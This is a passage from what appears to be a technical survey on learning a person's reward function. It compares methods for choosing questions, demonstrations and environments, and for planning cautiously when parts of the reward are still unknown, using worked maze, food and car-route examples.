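The version without a warm-up performed best, although the guarantees apply only to the version with one. Villin and colleagues can't calculate in practice how long the warm-up needs to be, so they set it to a third of the budget, which seems to have been too long. The theory also does not fully explain the advantage of active choice. The bound for active choice is better than the one for taking turns when there are more environments than identifiable directions, but this test had ten environments and 100 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state.

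### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

Villin and colleagues also tested the methods on sets of 100 random 49-square mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same worst-case regret after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60.

The active rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, the simulated expert has no reason to prefer any direction, so it wanders at random through the open squares. This shows the learner that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. When the expert later walks straight to a corner of another maze, the learner can attribute the choice to the goal there rather than to the squares along the way.

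Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, describe unsolvable mazes as giving no information, and see it as an advantage that expected regret tends to avoid them. If no policy can reach a goal, the choice of policy makes little difference, so expected regret is low even when the expert's behaviour would be informative.

The result depends heavily on how the expert behaves when nothing is at stake. A real person in a sealed maze might stand still and wait for instructions. Since waiting is one of the five available actions, the learner would infer that the person likes the starting square.

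### What carries over to comparisons

The theorems of Villin and colleagues do not cover comparisons, but the underlying idea does. With a linear reward, a comparison of trajectories A and B gives information about a direction v in proportion to

(v · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)))².

The identifiable subspace then consists of all combinations of the feature differences that the learner can show. As in the earlier simulator example, more answers cannot settle a choice that depends on a difference outside this subspace. Comparisons should therefore also have one error that shrinks with data and one that does not, although nobody has proved the same rates for them here.

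A single environment usually reveals more through comparisons than through demonstrations. In the maze with three goals, a demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, but the same person can compare walks to any two of them. Varying the environment should thus matter less for comparisons, provided that the learner asks about behaviour it would never choose. A decision-targeted rule doesn't ask about such behaviour, because it compares only policies that could be optimal. Varied environments could help such a rule most, since behaviour that no one would choose in one environment may be the best choice in another.

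The advantage of unsolvable mazes probably carries over less well to comparisons. Each demonstration in these experiments lasted 100 steps, and those 100 small choices could together show that the expert was indifferent. A single comparison between two equally good paths gives only one answer, which is effectively random. To detect indifference, the learner would have to repeat the question many times or let the person answer "about the same".

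### The cost of more environments

Changing a simulated environment can be as easy as moving an obstacle, but the learner has to plan in every environment it considers. If CRED tries 20 environments for a question and plans for 10 sets of weights in each, that question requires 200 plans. He and Dragan's method solves a planning problem for every combination of a sampled reward and a candidate scene. They could solve these problems in large batches because their driving model was simple and smooth, unlike many robot tasks.

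With expected regret, the amount of planning in each round grows with the number of earlier rounds, reaching a total of roughly 50,000 planning problems for ten environments and 100 rounds. Villin and colleagues avoid most of this by reusing policies that the learner already computes when it estimates the reward. The estimation still needs a policy for each environment used so far, and it recomputes these policies many times. This is fast in a grid with 49 squares, but it may not be feasible for tasks where planning is as slow as in the robot corridors.

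Physical environments take more effort to change, and moving the person between them takes time. Villin and colleagues offer two ways to reduce this burden. The learner can ask for several demonstrations before each change, up to a limit, and the guarantee is no weaker for the same total number of demonstrations. It can also select all the environments before the first demonstration, so that a laboratory can build and schedule them together. The second option has a looser guarantee because the selection can't respond to what the expert does.

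The person must also be able to understand the scene, so ReQueST scores realistic situations higher, while CRED relies on the designer to set a sensible range of parameters. He and Dragan list the lack of realistic distributions of environments as an open problem.

The guarantees of Villin and colleagues hold only for small environments, a finite list of dynamics and linear rewards. They also assume an expert who acts almost as the model predicts. If the expert makes systematic mistakes, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's regret, and more demonstrations do not remove that term. All their experts were simulated, so it is unknown how much of the fivefold saving in the mazes would remain with real people.

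## Preparing for changes nobody anticipated

The methods for aiming questions and choosing scenes need a target environment, or at least a range of possible ones, but some changes fall outside any range a designer would write down. When the passenger answered questions about the park and the market, perhaps nobody knew that the city would build an elevated road. The designer can still ask a few questions about parts of the reward that don't affect the current decision, check which parts the person's input doesn't determine, and make the car cautious about whatever remains unknown.

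### Keeping some questions in reserve

In the earlier example with 20 foods and ten ratings, the robot needed only two ratings to settle the first choice. Suppose nobody knows which of the other 18 foods the next map will offer, so the robot picks some at random for the person to rate. The table gives the expected regret when the next map offers a choice between two of the 18, again in standard deviations of a food's value.

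| Reserved ratings | Expected regret on the next map |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0 |

Eight reserved ratings cover fewer than half of the 18 foods but remove 55% of the expected regret, because rating even one of the two foods in a choice helps a lot.

Each rating is still much less valuable when the next map is unknown. The first reserved rating has only a one in nine chance of being about a food in the next choice. With 200 foods instead of 20, eight reserved ratings would remove only about 6% of the expected regret. A reserve protects better when a few features, such as speed and clearance, matter in most environments.

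Villin and colleagues use a reserve of this kind, a warm-up in which the learner takes each available environment in turn. In their theory, the warm-up is long enough once the learner has a minimum amount of information about every direction that the environments can reveal. A designer could adapt this rule to comparisons by spreading questions across the weights until the uncertainty about each one falls to a chosen limit. A decision-targeted rule could then choose the remaining questions.

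### Exploring first and asking afterwards

A robot that has only followed good routes has seen few of the states it might need to ask about. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) therefore separates exploration from questioning. In the first phase, the robot receives no reward for the task, only a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given state. The bonus shrinks as it repeats them, so it gradually covers the states it can reach. In the second phase, a person labels a small selection of the recorded moves as good or bad.

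To select the moves, the learner considers many possible models of the person's answers. If f(z) is the probability that the person calls move z good, the score of a move is

score(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where the maximum is over pairs of models f and f′ that nearly agree on all the moves selected so far. A high score means that the earlier labels could leave this answer open. The rule is parameter-targeted, since no policy appears in the score. The score doesn't depend on the labels either, so the learner can select all the moves before the person answers anything.

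Kong and Yang prove that, with high probability, the robot finds a nearly optimal policy using a number of labels of the order of

H · d² / Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task. The complexity of the possible answer models is d, which for a linear model is roughly the number of features. Δ measures the person's reliability. Someone who labels every move correctly at least 80% of the time has a Δ of about 0.3.

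A more accurate policy requires more exploration but no more labels, because the true reward of each move is either 0 or 1. Once the learner has estimated f(z) to within Δ, it can determine whether the person is more likely to call the move good or bad, and therefore the exact reward. The argument extends to a fixed number of evenly spaced reward levels, but not to a passenger's gradual trade-off between speed and clearance.

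The theorem's guarantee covers many tasks in one environment. The robot can reuse its exploration data for each task, but it needs new labels because each task has its own reward function. The guarantee does not cover a shift, in which the reward stays fixed and the environment changes. Still, the learned reward should be correct for every recorded move, including moves that the best policy never makes. If roadworks only reconnect familiar streets, the car could learn the new layout and plan again with the same reward. But a street that the car couldn't reach during exploration would remain unlabelled.

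In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 labels to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that did not select its questions needed about 200. Kong and Yang leave tests on larger, realistic tasks to future work.

The main objection to covering everything is the number of labels it requires. Doubling the number of features quadruples the upper bound on labels, even if no later environment depends on the new features. The number actually needed may grow more slowly, but some of the person's time will always go to features that never matter. Exploration without a reward also gives the robot no reason to avoid a trap, so it is safest in a simulator.

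### Finding what the person's input left open

A designer can avoid some of these questions by first checking what the person has already made clear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a method for doing this from demonstrations, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy watching the cup.

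Merker and colleagues represent this ambiguity by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that

P(trajectory A) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(A) + β₂w₂Φ₂(A) + …).

Here wᵢ is how much the person values feature i, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot cannot tell which one is zero.

The method is designed to find features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. The designer first simulates policies that pursue a feature and policies that ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then calculates how well each set of neglected features explains the variation in the real demonstrations. In a made-up example with two features, the observed variation in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.05 if the person attended to it and 0.30 if they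 neglected it. For cup angle, the likelihoods are 0.40 and 0.02. The four possible sets of neglected features are equally probable at the start.

| Neglected features | Likelihood of the variation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 | 13.6% |
| Laptop distance | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 81.6% |
| Cup angle | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.7% |
| Both | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 4.1% |

The robot tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to laptop distance and a low β to the other features, and it does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

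Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four relevant features. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the features the test identified led to better rewards than asking about random ones, although the size of the gain varied. In one case, the robot did well from the start even though the first demonstrations neglected height above the table, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low.

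Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before giving extra demonstrations, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, watched the robot perform the task, or received no guidance. The learned reward improved by about 2% of the range of possible scores when they heard the explanation, and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. Much of the difference came from the β values. Without these values, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse. When Merker and colleagues used the values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation seems to help largely because it lets the robot assume what the person was attending to.

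The study did not test whether the robot can find the gap by itself, because the robot's explanations always named the right feature. The participants also knew that all four features mattered, so no participant could be indifferent to the laptop. The explanations did not reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them.

Comparisons have a similar ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

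log-odds = η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the values of the options, β is the person's attention to the comparison, and η is a default tendency to pick one of them. If a person picks the first option 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. A difference in value of 1 with full attention (β = 1) explains this, and so does a difference of 10 with a β of 0.1. Two equally good options with a default of 1 would also produce it. Collecting more answers of the same kind only measures the 73% more precisely. Directing the person's attention to a feature, as Merker and colleagues do, could help to separate the explanations.

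The variation test can find a feature that the person neglected, but it may miss one that the environment held constant, which is the kind an unexpected change is most likely to expose. On an empty road, every drive has full clearance, whether or not the driver cares about it. If the designer's simulations use the same road, clearance doesn't vary in the drives or the simulations, and the test reveals nothing. If the simulations include traffic, the lack of variation in the drives looks like careful attention, and the robot wrongly concludes that clearance is settled.

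The robot must also limit the number of features it considers, because each one doubles the number of possible sets. Four features give 16 sets, and 20 give more than a million. In tests with four extra, irrelevant objects, Merker and colleagues had a large language model remove features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This reduces the number of questions but ties them to the current task. To prepare for unknown changes, a designer would have to ask the language model what people care about across many tasks, which would produce a longer list of features.

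### Acting cautiously on what remains unknown

Some parts of the reward will still be uncertain when the questions end. The system can account for this when it plans, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about what the engineer wants in the training environments, as He and Dragan later did.

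In their main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the engineer doesn't think to penalize it. Rewards with and without a lava penalty lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the engineer's choice gives the robot no reason to favour one over the other. When lava appears on a new map, the robot draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst of them:

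choose the trajectory A that maximizes min w · Φ(A), over the sampled weights w.

Some of the sampled rewards penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each step. This is more cautious, since the robot can assume that the engineer hates dirt at one step and grass at the next. It also worked more reliably with a limited sample of rewards, because the sample needs only at least one reward that makes each type of terrain bad. The whole-trajectory version needs a single reward that captures the worst case for every type at once.

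In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, the cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that followed the written reward literally. It also handled a case in which two sensors always gave matching readings during training, but one then detected lava as the target and the other detected it as grass. Training had not shown which sensor the reward should depend on, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

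Caution can lead to a worse choice when the unknown feature turns out to be harmless. Suppose the usual road is worth 5 to the passenger. The elevated road is faster and worth 8, minus an unknown penalty for height between 0 and 4.

| True penalty for height | Value of the elevated road | Loss from taking it | Loss from taking the usual road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
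| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A car that plans for the worst-case return stays on the usual road, because a certain 5 is better than a possible 4. If the passenger doesn't mind heights, the car gives up 3 on every trip to guard against a loss of only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. If the passenger is available when the road opens, one question about heights could prevent both losses.

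The worst-case return also depends on what the designer counts as zero. If the usual road counts as zero, the elevated road is worth between −1 and 3, so the car stays on the usual road. If the elevated road counts as zero, the usual road is worth between −3 and 1, so the car takes the elevated road, even though the passenger's possible preferences are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested several reference points and got the best results with the average behaviour from training, probably because the new maps were similar to the training maps.

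Lazzati and Metelli plan with minimax regret, which avoids this problem because it compares the two roads under the same reward, so the reference point cancels. The car can lose at most 1 by taking the elevated road and at most 3 by taking the usual road, so it takes the elevated road. If the penalty for height could be as high as 10, the car could lose up to 7 on the elevated road and would stay on the usual road.

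The car can make this calculation after the road opens, so the designer doesn't have to predict the change. But the car must have stored all the rewards that fit the passenger's answers, not just a single estimate.

In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a road has balls, squares and triangles in its lanes, and a simulated person values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must use six pieces of feedback to estimate how much better it is to keep moving right than left. Across the rewards that fit the feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked an arbitrary reward that fits, the error could have been twice as large. The true difference is 0.39.

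The learner cannot even tell from the feedback which direction is better, since the range includes negative and positive values. If it had to choose, it would do best to move right, where it could lose at most 0.62, rather than left, where it could lose up to 1.02. When even the best choice has an unacceptable worst case, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, if that is impossible, accepting a weaker guarantee.

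The efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates the difference between two given policies. The version published in 2026, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, has the same restriction. Planning a whole new policy this way is harder, although the approximations to minimax regret described earlier may help in small environments.

### When the model has no feature for what matters

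A reserve, a diagnosis and a cautious planner can all fail without warning if the reward model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the car's only features are speed and clearance, and the elevated road and a tunnel are equal on both. Then

w · (Φ(elevated road) − Φ(tunnel)) = 0 for every possible w.

A parameter-targeted rule assigns no value to comparing the two, the diagnosis finds no open weight that separates them, and the calculated worst-case loss is zero, even though the passenger may be terrified of heights. Villin and colleagues identify a part of the transfer error that more demonstrations cannot remove, but it also excludes this danger because their theory assumes that the known features can express the true reward. Kong and Yang make a similar assumption about the person's answers, and Merker and colleagues start from a given list of features.

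A robot can sometimes avoid a danger that its model has no named feature for. In the harder simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical measurements of each square. Lava produced unusual measurements, so some of the possible rewards penalized it, and the cautious robot avoided it. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then had to receive one of those three labels. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set the engineer chooses from, so the robot can consider features that the engineer's reward never used, as long as its inputs contain them.

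Keeping more raw inputs makes the other problems worse. Going from four features to 50 raises Kong and Yang's bound on labels about 156-fold and gives a cautious robot many more unfamiliar things to avoid. Extra inputs also don't help if none of them records the relevant difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a linear reward based on each square's colour values would probably fail to represent what the engineer wants.

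The person's answers can sometimes reveal that a feature is missing. If the model scores the elevated road and the tunnel equally, it predicts that the passenger will choose each half the time. If the passenger instead chooses the tunnel ten times out of ten, which would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries, the designer should suspect a missing feature. However, neither information gain nor a decision-targeted rule would select this question, because under the model its answer cannot change any weight. The designer should therefore choose some of the reserved questions at random or by hand, and check whether the model predicts the answers.
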